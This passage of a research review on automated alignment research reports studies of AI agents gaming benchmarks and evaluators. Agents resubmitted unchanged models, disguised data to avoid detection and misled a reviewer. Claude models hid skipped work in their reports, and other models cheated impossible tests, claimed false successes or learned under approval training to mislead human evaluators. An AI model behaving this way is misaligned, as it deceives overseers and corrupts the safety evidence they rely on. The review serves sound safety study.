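The improvements carried over to other tests. For all ten failures, models trained with the top method did better than the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues then tested the models with Petri, an automated auditing tool. The trained models did better than the originals on almost every failure and at almost every conversation length. The Petri results are much stronger evidence than the agents' own scores, because nobody had used them to choose the methods.

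The hidden benchmarks tested the same kind of failure as the visible ones. The hidden test for power seeking used new games from a benchmark the agents had already worked on. For deception, the researchers looked for other cases of a model lying under pressure, and regarded lying on instruction as a different problem. A good result therefore shows that a fix works on new examples of a known fault, but not that the model is honest in general.

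### When a higher score stops meaning a safer model

Chen and colleagues found that agents working on only one benchmark did not produce a method that generalised. In one run, agents tried to make a model resist prompt injection and saw their score on a single benchmark. The winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks it closed 2% and −12%, which means the model got worse on one of them. The agents did not need to cheat to get this result, because they optimised what the researchers measured.

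Several benchmarks gave better results, but the top of the leaderboard was a poor guide to which method was safest. For deception, the untrained model's Petri score was 7.5 out of 10, where lower is safer. A method near the middle of the leaderboard reduced it to 5.4. The winning method scored 5.7, which is no better given the noise. For prompt injection, the winner did slightly better than the middle method, scoring 2.1 against 2.5. The researchers audited only four methods for each failure, so they can't tell whether progress had stopped or only slowed. Still, much of the later rise in the benchmark score may have added little safety.

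Another way to raise a safety score is to make the model refuse more. In a larger experiment, agents spent a week trying to fix ten faults at once in a 32-billion-parameter model. The highest-scoring submission got 48 out of 100, but the evaluator rejected it because the model had started to refuse harmless requests. The best submission to pass scored 22. The researchers had expected excessive refusals and built in a check for them, but they could not have done this for a side effect they hadn't thought of.

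The checks on general ability were also fairly weak. According to Chen and colleagues, a method usually passed unless a score fell by more than about 11 to 13 points. The winning methods made models worse at following precise instructions for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The method that closed 96% of the reward-hacking gap also lowered its model's score on school mathematics by 10 points. Each drop in instruction-following was small enough on its own to be noise, so the evaluator let it through. Chance is a much less likely explanation for drops in all ten cases, a pattern that a reviewer checking the results one by one would have missed.

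### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. The participants had up to eight hours per idea, and their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The participants only wrote proposals, which the research team coded. They could not run an experiment, see what went wrong and try again, whereas each team of agents typically had more than 150 attempts. For three of the seven failures, none of the participants' ideas both passed the capability check and scored above zero. A participant who had seen such a result might have fixed the problem in an afternoon.

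The agents' result also benefits from luck, because it is the best of many noisy scores. As a made-up example, suppose 150 methods are equally good and noise typically moves each score up or down by 3 points. On average, the highest-scoring method will appear about 8 points better than it is. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and don't treat the comparison as direct.

Anthropic's summary reports that agents closed 85% of the deception gap on average over several runs, while the human proposals closed 20%. These averages aren't directly comparable, because the agents' figure includes only winners, each chosen from many attempts, while the human figure includes every idea. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

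In a separate test, agents that started from a human idea did about as well as agents that chose their own direction. Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. But the agents still relied on human judgement about what to measure, because people had already chosen the failures and the benchmarks, and had inspected examples from each benchmark by hand.

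### A weaker model works on a stronger one

Chen and colleagues also tried an arrangement closer to Agent N aligning Agent N+1. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, from before most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but could not change the training method. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best closed 65% of the safety gap with around 2,400 training examples. The version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released closed 72%.

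In this trial, the agent was trying to improve the Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent test. The 65% therefore deserves less confidence than the Petri results on the small models. Anthropic calls the solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure, but that figure compares only the amount of data and performance on ten measured failures. Nobody tested whether the improvements would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks. The trial also did not estimate the probability that Opus 4.8 was scheming.

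### Cheating under closer supervision

After the main runs, another copy of Opus 4.8 read the agents' transcripts, including their reasoning, and found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 transcripts (2.4%). In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In 10 cases, agents built training data to imitate a benchmark's format while trying to avoid detection, and in 8 they tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one cheating attempt reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a method that the paper reports.

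These attempts were gaming, whereas the poor transfer from a single benchmark and the loss of general ability could result from honest work. The distinction is less useful for judging the size of the error, because an agent that resubmits an unchanged model and a researcher who reports the best of 150 honest attempts both get a score that is partly luck.

The 2.4% includes only detected cheating, so the true rate could be higher. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of it, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal plans to cheat in its reasoning, but warns that this may not be true of future models.

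### How the claims changed between versions

The first version of the paper had "reliably" in its title, and its abstract claimed that the methods worked while preserving general capability. The version on Anthropic's blog kept the title but changed the abstract to "largely preserving", which better fits the losses in instruction-following. The later version dropped "reliably" from the title and limited the claim to "well-characterized" failures. Its abstract also describes the human proposals as one-shot methods, meaning that the participants could not revise them.

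The narrower title better describes what the agents achieved. They can improve a model's behaviour when people already know the fault and have several reasonable ways to measure it. In the blog version, Chen and colleagues argue that the work is comparatively safe to automate because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". That is true of an individual attempt, although a language model grades some of the benchmarks. But they also point out that some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and an agent that works towards a score can do nothing about those.

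## What agents get wrong in open-ended research

When agents work towards a benchmark score, people have already made the hardest judgements by choosing the benchmark. In open-ended research, an agent has to decide for itself which hypotheses to test, what evidence would settle the question and when the answer is good enough to report. It can get any of these decisions wrong while sincerely trying to do the job.

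### Two questions with unpublished answers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central question from each of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public. The agents therefore couldn't remember the answers or look them up. The papers' authors then graded the agents' work as if reviewing it for the conference.

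One question, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, was about language models' personas, meaning their stable patterns of behaviour. Personas matter for alignment because they affect, for example, how readily a model cheats during training. The agent had to find out whether researchers can break a persona down into traits and control each one by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training.

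The other question concerned models that make predictions from tables of data, such as clinical or financial records. Their accuracy can drop without warning when new data differ from the examples they work from. The agent had to design an alarm to detect a harmful drop without the correct predictions.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 to spend on the model, additional credit for GPUs, web access, and six days, including a one-day extension. The agents did all the engineering, surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both papers, giving the persona paper a 2 and the alarm paper a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

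Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew an AI had written the work and may have favoured their own approach to the question. They had also spent months on their own papers, and no human researcher attempted either question in six days for comparison. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team doubt that AI systems will soon improve themselves at a runaway pace, which could have influenced how they read the results. But they published the reviews in full, and the reviewers' objections are specific.

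The team repeated the alarm experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's agent software. This agent used a real dataset that had changed over time or place, while the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial changes. Otherwise it failed in much the same way. Its experiments were too small to support a conclusion, and it contributed nothing new.

### Choosing the question and designing the test

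Both agents started with hypotheses similar to the authors' early ideas, but gave up the most ambitious ones on weak evidence. The persona agent had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods. When a quick test of the first gave some positive results, it ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours.

The other agent rejected six approaches to building the alarm within fourteen hours. It then switched to arguing that no alarm of the required kind could exist. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up may have encouraged this, because the agent had to produce a paper and could not report that it had failed. Still, it had 110 hours left to try something else.

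The persona agent also chose a poor measure of success. It trained a model on text typical of a trait, such as formality, then counted how many of the model's words appeared on a list of words associated with that trait. A model could score well by repeating vocabulary from its training without becoming more formal in any other way. David Africa, who reviewed the paper, called the measure weak and potentially circular. He also thought the agent had hand-picked its five main traits, and noted that the results did not hold when it expanded the set to ten.

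A human researcher might have made the same mistakes. The file name scheming_test.py, in the example from Bowkis and colleagues, is a less familiar kind of design error, because few people would think of a file name as part of the experiment. They add that similar leaks could be much harder to see. Language models can sometimes recognise an author from slight clues in a text, so the wording of a test might reveal its purpose even if its file has a neutral name.

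An agent also has to choose which data to test its idea on. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined this choice in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that automate research from the idea to the finished paper. They invented a task that neither system could have seen in training, in which a program must learn a hidden rule for sorting strings of coloured shapes. Each system had to pick four of 20 datasets for its evaluation.

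Agent Laboratory took the first four datasets on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice, although the researchers shuffled the list each time. The AI Scientist v2 spread its choices fairly evenly over five levels of difficulty until the researchers showed it the best earlier score on each dataset. The share of its choices from the easiest level then rose from 18% to 47%. A reader of the resulting paper would see only four reasonable-looking datasets and a good score.

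### Preparing the data and selecting the results

To find out whether the systems looked at the test answers, Luo and colleagues made 20% or 30% of those answers wrong. If 20% of the answers are wrong at random, even a program that has learned the true rule will agree with only about 80% of them. A much higher score suggests that the system looked at the test answers.

In four of 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported an accuracy above 97% after replacing the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it had generated itself. It had not looked at the answers, but its papers did not always disclose the replacement. Agent Laboratory did something similar in two of its 20 runs and disclosed it in neither paper. In one case, it wrote in its logs that the reason was faster training and prototyping. Easier data are sensible for a first trial of code, but the system then reported the trial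 as its result.

Both systems also used test scores to choose between experiments, as Anthropic's agents had done in the April study, so the scores they reported were likely to be too high. Luo and colleagues took sets of five experiments, ranked by their results on the training and validation data, and swapped the test scores so that the worst experiment had the best one. After the swap, the AI Scientist v2 selected the worst experiment in 49% of trials, up from 0%, and Agent Laboratory did so in 10%, up from 1%. The systems' developers share the blame, since they let the component that selects experiments see the test scores.

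Agents can catch some mistakes in their own analysis. During the work on the alarm, a repeat of the experiment on a second model appeared to reverse the main finding, but the agent checked the statistics and found an error. Kirgis and colleagues also found five cases in which a subagent, a helper that does work for the main agent, invented or misreported a result. The main agent had been told to double-check this work and caught all five.

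### Drawing the conclusion and writing it up

The alarm paper failed mainly because of its reasoning. The agent tested a few of the model's internal signals and found that none gave a better warning than methods that ignore the model's internals. It concluded that no internal signal would. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, an author of the original paper, called this "a huge leap" and compared it to proving a general claim with an example. He knew from his own work that these signals fail, so he accepted the measurements and rejected only what the agent inferred from them.

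The same mistake would be dangerous in a safety assessment. An agent could try several ways to detect scheming in a new model, find nothing, and report that the model was not scheming, when it had only shown that those methods did not detect any.

The persona paper contained a milder case that does concern safety. Earlier research had found that a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples can start to misbehave much more widely. The agent trained a model to imitate only the tone of such a misaligned model, and the misbehaviour did not spread. Africa thought this could be a significant finding, but he also suspected that the agent failed to produce harmful behaviour largely because its training sets were small. Such behaviour is hard to produce even under good conditions. The result could mean that imitating tone alone is harmless or that the experiment was too weak to reveal the harm.

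Neither agent hid these weaknesses. Automated reviewers pointed out many of them during the work, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of designing better experiments. Nguyen praised how openly the alarm paper stated its limitations but gave it the lowest possible score. Nguyen and the other reviewer both found the writing so dense that they struggled to tell what mattered. A paper this dense can mislead a busy reader even if it states every flaw.

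### Proofs that look correct

Someone has to check an agent's work even in mathematics, which should be the safest place to use one because a proof is either valid or not. In *Gödel Test*, Feldman and Karbasi (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 five new problems from their own field, which studies how to choose the best combination of items when each added item brings less extra value. They expected a strong student to solve each within a day. GPT-5 received one or two relevant papers for each problem and no hints.

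The model produced nearly correct proofs for three of the problems. For one of these, it found a different bound from the one Feldman and Karbasi had expected, and when they checked it, they discovered that their conjecture was false. The model failed on the other two problems, both of which required combining ideas from different proofs. The researchers report that its false proofs for these two looked plausible, even convincing, until they examined the details and found deep flaws.

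One of the nearly correct proofs shows how a gap can escape notice. GPT-5 relied on the inequality

⟨v, ∇f(y)⟩ ≥ f(y + v) − f(y).

Here f gives the value of a point y whose coordinates all lie between 0 and 1, and v is a step that increases some of them. The left side of the inequality estimates the gain from the step using the slope at y. The right side is the actual gain, which is no larger than the estimate because returns diminish. The inequality makes sense only if no coordinate of y + v exceeds 1, since f is undefined beyond that. GPT-5 neither stated nor checked this condition. The step is always small enough in this proof, so the omission doesn't invalidate it, but it could invalidate another proof.

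Models have since become much better at mathematics. According to *OEIS Open* (2026), the newest models resolved 43–44% of a sample of open conjectures about number sequences, for up to $200 per conjecture. The conjectures were stated in a formal language, in which a computer can check every step of a proof, so a false proof would be caught even if it looked convincing. Few claims in alignment research are stated in such a language. For example, nobody knows how to state formally that an experiment on a small model is relevant to a much larger one.

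### Unfinished work and impossible tasks

Most of these mistakes have so far looked like poor judgement, but Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research describes something closer to misreporting. He asked Claude Opus 4.5 to do a small research project that included reproducing a paper on the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned "A is B" tends to miss that B is A. The model often skipped substantial parts of the project, or did less than he had asked, and left this out of its report.

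The skipped parts were typically the harder ones, where the model was more likely to fail and a program could not easily check the work. When Greenblatt asked the model whether it had followed all the instructions, it usually answered immediately that it hadn't. He guesses that training rewarded models for avoiding parts of a task where a failure would be obvious, and for not mentioning that they had done so. Claude Opus 4.6 had the same problem to a lesser degree.

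These are one researcher's observations, and he tends to give models tasks at the edge of their ability. In April 2026, he estimated about a 70% chance that this behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year. He thought it would very likely persist on tasks that are very difficult to check, such as those on which human experts often disagree.

Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' figures on impossible coding tasks, which measure different but related behaviours. Anthropic's 45% for Claude Opus 4.7 is the rate at which the model tried to cheat the tests, whereas OpenAI's 29% for GPT-5.5 is the rate at which the model falsely claimed success. A model could cheat and openly admit it, or falsely claim success without trying to cheat, so the two rates do not show which model is more honest.

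Anthropic's rate also depends heavily on the instructions. When the prompt told Opus 4.7 not to cheat, the rate fell from 45% to 12.5%. The same instruction reduced the rate for Opus 4.6 only from 45% to 37.5%, and for Claude Mythos Preview from 37.5% to 20%. These rates are all multiples of 2.5%, which would fit about 40 attempts per model. If so, differences of a few points mean little, but the drop for Opus 4.7 is too large to be chance.

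The developer's own reporting on such tests has contained errors. In September 2025, Anthropic (2025) corrected figures for impossible coding tasks in the system card for Claude Opus 4, more than three months after publishing them. A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests, and safety assessments use this kind of evidence.

### How much of this is honest error

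None of these studies found evidence of scheming, so the remaining explanations are honest error and work shaped to please or to score well. Greenblatt doubts that the behaviour he saw reflects intentional sabotage or a coherent hidden goal, and thinks habits from training explain it better. The rest of the evidence divides roughly as follows.

| What happened | More likely source | Reason for doubt |
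|---|---|---|
| Agents gave up ideas after weak tests and drew sweeping conclusions (Kirgis and colleagues) | Honest error | A quick negative result also let an agent finish its paper |
| Agent Laboratory took the first datasets on a list (Luo and colleagues) | Honest error | Training may have rewarded quick choices that nobody questions |
| Systems replaced the supplied data without saying so (Luo and colleagues) | Unclear | It saved time, but it could also raise the score |
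| GPT-5 wrote convincing false proofs (Feldman and Karbasi) | Probably honest error | Training may have rewarded proofs that merely look complete |
| Claude models presented unfinished work as finished (Redwood Research) | Work shaped to please | A model may have lost track of its instructions |
| Claude models tried to cheat impossible tests (Anthropic) | Work shaped to score well | A model may have thought that passing the tests was the task |
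| GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success (OpenAI) | Work shaped to please | A model may have misjudged its own code |

Most of the errors in current models that Bowkis and colleagues cite are cheating or overselling, which reveal little about agents that are trying to do what their operators want. Of their examples, only the false proofs are probably honest mistakes.

Kirgis and colleagues' study is therefore better evidence about such agents. They read the raw records of the models' output and all the code the agents saved, and found no significant reward hacking. The agents had begun with more attractive claims and abandoned them when the results were negative. This suggests serious errors of judgement would remain even if developers eliminated cheating. But the original authors quickly recognised the work as bad in these two cases, so the study is evidence that honest errors occur, not that they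 escape detection.

One source of error can also lead to another. Greenblatt found that models working on very hard tasks were sometimes wrong about something important, apparently because another AI's account had misled them. If one agent oversells a result and another believes it, the second agent has made an honest mistake.

Researchers can sometimes separate the two kinds of error by changing what the agent stands to gain. Luo and colleagues gave each system two equally valid measures of accuracy, one that gave more weight to strings with many different shapes and one that favoured strings with many different colours. They then altered the test answers so that the results looked worse on one of the measures. An agent that wanted to look good should have reported the other measure. When the shape measure came first on the list, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs,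 including the ten in which it made the results look worse. A wish to look good cannot explain the choice in those ten runs. When the colour measure came first, the system reported both measures in 17 of 20 runs. In the other three it reported only the shape measure, which made the results look better, but three runs are too few to establish a motive.

A model's responses to direct questions and clearer instructions are also evidence, but they are harder to interpret. A model that admits to unfinished work when asked may have known about it all along, or may have checked only because of the question. Likewise, Opus 4.7 may cheat less after an explicit instruction because it now understands what the user wants, or because it already understood and now expects to be caught.

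A finished paper contains none of this evidence, and even the full records may not settle the matter. Some collaborators of Kirgis and colleagues argued that accepting a negative result too early was similar to reward hacking, but the published study uses that term only for work that deceives its evaluator into giving a high score.

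## Why reviewers miss errors in AI-generated research

The reviewers who rejected the two AI-written papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study had spent months working on the same questions. Few reviewers of automated research will be as well prepared, and developers may have trained the agents on the judgements of people similar to those reviewing the work. Bowkis and colleagues therefore expect agents' errors to be harder to find than those of human researchers. They give several reasons, some much better supported than others.

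### How training on approval changes the errors that remain

When developers train an agent on human approval, only the errors that raters notice become rarer, because only those lower the rating. If a missed error makes a result look cleaner, training may even make it more common. This can happen without the agent detecting the error or trying to hide it.

Suppose an agent submits 1,000 results, of which 700 are correct (the numbers here are invented). Reviewers accept 95% of the correct results and 30% of the wrong ones. That is 665 correct results and 90 wrong ones, so 12% of the accepted results are wrong. If training raises the acceptance rate for wrong results to 80%, reviewers accept 240 wrong results, and 27% of the accepted results are wrong, even though the agent makes no more errors than before.

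Training could also have a better effect. Before training, reviewers caught 210 wrong results and missed 90. If the agent learned to get all 210 right, only the 90 missed errors would remain.

| Out of 1,000 results | Before training | Errors become harder to see | Visible errors disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong results submitted | 300 | 300 | 90 |
| Wrong results accepted | 90 | 240 | 90 |
| All results accepted | 755 | 905 | 955 |
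| Share of accepted results that are wrong | 12% | 27% | 9% |

Reviewers can't tell from their own records which of these has happened, because they accept more results in both cases. Even in the better case, a second review by similar people would find nothing, because the only errors left are ones that such reviewers miss.

Which effect is stronger probably depends on what the agent can learn. An agent that can find the right answer can reliably win approval by being right, but when the problem is too hard for it, it can win more approval only by being more convincing. The danger is therefore greatest on tasks that are hard both to do and to judge.

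### Experiments on approval training

In the best-known test, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train small language models on two tasks. One was to answer a question about a long passage and argue for the answer. The other was to write a program to solve a problem. The researchers knew the correct answers, so they could count how often people approved wrong ones.

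The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Training the models raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved the models' accuracy. Evaluators approved 41% of the wrong answers before training and 65% after it. With a different reward model (a model that predicts how people would rate an answer), the figure rose from 47% to 70%, and for wrong programs it rose from 30% to 48%. These figures cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the difficulty of the problems can't explain the rise.

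After training, the errors were harder to see. Before training, a model might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. Wrong programs had typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but after training some passed every test. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their tests. Evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs, so they had not become lazier.

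Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that uses a model's internal signals. It had recognised flawed programs almost perfectly when they came from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on the approval-trained model. A method that catches deliberate deception may therefore miss unintended errors.

Part of this evidence has since become much weaker. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and found that training had cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model was never given the passage. As a result, the trained model could not learn to answer correctly, because the reward model had no way to assess whether its answers were correct and most examples lacked the necessary information.

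Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the two reward models, using the full passages and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. They then removed the text that the original experiment had left out, but kept the newer model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose. The missing text explains why the model failed to improve, but may not be enough to make it worse. They did not repeat the experiment with human evaluators.

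The original researchers replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the LessWrong version of the critique. They said that many companies can't afford to train on long texts, and that they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate reviewers who have no time to check a long source. This resembles some research review, but it is a harsher test than the word "standard" suggests. The critique affects the programming result less. Training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The strongest human evidence therefore comes from ten students judging a small model's programs.

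Later work supports parts of the argument. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF increased the share of answers with the top rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On one benchmark, RLHF also increased unverified claims, vague wording, empty rhetoric and misleading use of true statements. These patterns could make research harder to judge, but the experiment did not count the errors that reviewers missed.

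Zhang (2026) tested the selection of errors more directly in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, using automatic tests in place of human reviewers. One copy of a small model earned rewards for passing about three tests per programming task, and another for passing about a hundred different ones. Some programs passed the weak tests but failed the strong ones, and 48% of these were actually wrong. The weak tests thus kept rewarding bugs, but the share of programs that passed only the weak tests did not grow during training, and the model had produced the same wrong outputs before training began. The two copies performed almost equally well on new tasks.

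This fits the better case in the table, in which the checker's blind spots remain after training, but the model does not learn to exploit them. Zhang claims this only for short training runs on small models, and cites other experiments in which models exploited a flawed reward more as training went on. In another experiment Zhang cites, picking the best-rated of several answers inflated scores much as training did. A research programme that forwards only its agents' most convincing papers could therefore select for hidden errors even if it never trains the agents on approval.

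### Errors unlike human ones

Bowkis and colleagues also expect reviewers to miss some errors, such as the file name that reveals a test's purpose, because no human would make them. Such errors can arise without training on approval, and they may be easy to correct once someone notices them.

There is evidence that AI and human errors differ. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared more than 500,000 code samples. The AI-written code was simpler and more repetitive, but it contained more unused parts, leftover debugging code and serious security vulnerabilities. The human code had more faults that make code hard to maintain. A reviewer who looks for the usual human faults may therefore miss those in AI code. But the study did not test whether reviewers could find the faults, and leftover debugging code is not hard to spot.

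Models also learn from human work and copy its mistakes. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) tested seven models on completing bug-prone code and found that 44% of the bugs they produced were identical to past bugs. Those models are now old, and current agents may differ. But it remains a conjecture that unfamiliar errors are common enough to make agents' work harder to review overall.

Approval training could make errors less familiar over time. The trained programs in the 2024 experiment contained fewer of the common mistakes that evaluators usually check for, so the remaining errors were less like the ones evaluators expected.

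Reviewers miss other errors because the finished paper doesn't show them, as when an automated system replaces its data without disclosing it. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a study in which four of seven AI-written manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers. It also reports audits of papers from two automated research systems. About half of the papers were flawed, and audits that used only the manuscript were 53.7% accurate, barely better than chance. With records of how the system had done the work, accuracy rose to 81.5%. More careful reading of the papers would probably have helped much less.

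### More work than people can review

Agents produce research quickly, so they will make more errors in total even if the error rate stays constant. Reviewers may also have less time for each result. The best measurements of this come from software, where someone is supposed to review each proposed change, called a pull request, before merging it into the program.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The company reached the target ten months later. By then each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests, and human reviewers increasingly approved them without comment. Automated review covered more of the work than human review did.

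Yet the company did not have to undo or repair merged changes any more often. Perhaps the extra review had been unnecessary, or the automated reviewers had replaced it well enough. Some bugs may also have gone unnoticed, though customers often find serious ones when they use the program. A mistaken conclusion about whether a model is scheming may go unnoticed until the model does harm.

In public software projects, merged changes written by AI agents need fixes slightly more often than those written by people. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) found that 3.7% of agents' changes needed a fix within 30 days, compared with 2.3% of human ones. Within the same projects, the odds were 1.62 times as high for agents. Some of the agents' errors may have got through because nobody reviewed the changes, since an earlier study cited in the paper found no record of human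 review for 61% of agents' pull requests. The difference therefore doesn't show that reviewers were more likely to miss errors in agents' work.

The results also vary by agent. According to *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), project maintainers undid changes by OpenAI's Codex about half as often as human changes over 90 days, and changes by another agent, Devin, about 1.3 times as often. The rates for three other agents were no different from the human rate.

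Other evidence suggests that many agent changes get little attention. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) found that when projects merged an agent's performance improvement, they typically did so in under two minutes, compared with more than two and a half hours for a human's. But people who do review AI-generated code may put more effort into it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human code.

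These field studies count only the errors that someone later found. Nobody knows how many errors the code contained, so none of the studies measures the share that reviewers catch.

### Deference to automation

A reviewer with plenty of time may still trust a machine too much. Psychologists call this automation bias, and Bowkis and colleagues cite Goddard and colleagues' 2012 paper on it when they warn about hurried review. The bias is older than language models. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes studies in which spreadsheet users were far more likely to accept a wrong value than to reject a correct one, and became more confident when the spreadsheet produced any values at all. In a more recent study, beginning programmers assumed that AI-written code was correct even after being warned that it might contain bugs.

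Explanations can increase this trust. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people judged answers from an AI that was right half the time, and they accepted more answers when they saw its reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. The share of accepted answers that were wrong (12% and 27% in the example above) was especially high when the explanation argued only for the answer, and lowest when people saw points for and against. A research paper usually argues for its conclusion, so agents' papers might be easier to review if the agents also had to present the best case against it.

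These participants were mostly not experts, and alignment researchers may be more sceptical. Some software projects seem wary of AI-written work. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) found that they merged openly AI-written changes less often than undisclosed ones. Automation bias is well established in general, but its size among expert reviewers of alignment research is unknown. Help from an AI reviewer does not necessarily remove it. In an experiment described in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), expert developers who received AI-written reviews found more minor problems but did not find a greater number of serious ones.

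### Arguments people cannot follow

Bowkis and colleagues' most speculative reason is that the methods for aligning superintelligent systems may depend on concepts people don't have, or on rules of thumb an agent has learned from enormous amounts of data. A reviewer might then be unable to find an error even with unlimited time and no bias.

Such a reviewer could reject everything they didn't understand, losing any good research among it, or they could trust the agent's record on easier problems. If they accepted everything, 30% of the accepted research in the earlier example would be wrong, the same share as before review.

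No experiment has yet tested how well reviewers catch errors in alignment research that is beyond human understanding. The nearest examples are the dense papers and unreadable programs that AI agents already produce, but people could understand most of these if they were written more clearly. Formal proofs are an exception, because a computer can check them even if no person can follow them.

### Is human research any easier to review?

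Human researchers also write to please reviewers. Journals prefer positive results, which make up more than 85% of the published literature, according to work cited in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026). A scientist who learns what gets published goes through something like approval training, and may pick up a field's bad habits without meaning to mislead.

Reviewers often miss the resulting errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises controlled trials in which researchers inserted errors or weaknesses into manuscripts. Reviewers found between a quarter and a third of them, and training the reviewers helped little. The assumption that reviewers initially pass only 30% of wrong results may therefore be too optimistic. If they already pass 70%, then 24% of accepted results are wrong before the AI is trained. Even if training the AI led reviewers to accept every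 wrong result, that share would rise only to 31%. A reviewer who misses one error may still reject the paper for another reason, but weak human review leaves less room for AI to make things worse.

There are still reasons to expect stronger selection in AI research. A scientist receives a limited number of reviews in a career and learns slowly from them, whereas training can apply many thousands of judgements to one model, and every copy of that model inherits the result. People also treat careless writing as a sign of careless work, but agents can write fluently about a bad experiment. But developers can keep complete records of an agent's work and, where they can check the answer, train it on correctness instead of approval. When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness in 2024, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often.

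To find out whether reviewers miss more errors in AI-generated research than in human research, researchers would need questions with known answers, so that they could count the missed errors. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using completed research that the agents could not have seen, or problems that experts can judge but non-experts can't. Reviewers could then assess wrong answers from people and from agents without knowing who wrote them, and with the same time for each. If they accepted more of the agents' wrong answers, that would show that agents' errors are harder to see.

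Changing one condition at a time would help identify the cause. If the gap appeared only after approval training, selection would be the likely explanation. If it existed before, that would point to unfamiliar errors or the agents' fluency. Researchers could measure the effect of volume by giving reviewers less time, and the effect of deference by telling them which answers came from an AI. The 2024 experiment compared models before and after training but had no human-written answers. The software studies compare agents with people but include only errors that someone found.

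The experiment would also have to record how often each author is wrong. Suppose a human researcher and an agent each submit 1,000 results. The human gets 300 wrong and reviewers pass 30% of those, while the agent gets 100 wrong and reviewers pass 60%. Reviewers are twice as likely to miss the agent's errors, but they pass 60 of them, compared with 90 of the human's.

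## How sound results add up to a wrong safety assessment

Even if reviewers caught every error in every paper, the overall safety assessment could still be badly wrong. Someone has to combine the papers into one probability that the next model is scheming, and the right way to combine them depends on how they are related. Bowkis and colleagues treat mistakes in this step as a separate way for automated alignment research to fail. Each paper can be correct, including its stated uncertainty, while the combined conclusion is far too confident.

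### Combining evidence with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to many results when probabilities are written as odds. If a model is as likely to be safe as to be scheming, the odds are 1 to 1. Each new result multiplies the odds of safety by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the model is safe divided by its probability if the model is scheming:

odds after n results = odds before × ratio₁ × ratio₂ × … × ratioₙ.

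Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each paper adds a fixed amount to the total evidence, and two modest results count twice as much as one.

Summing the evidence from separate results works only if the results are independent given the truth about the model. Suppose one team runs a flawed honesty test that any model would pass, and another team repeats it. Once the first team has reported a pass, the second pass is almost certain whether or not the model is honest, so it should hardly change anyone's mind. The correct likelihood ratio for the second result also takes the first result as given, which the simple sum ignores.

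### Ten papers that share an assumption

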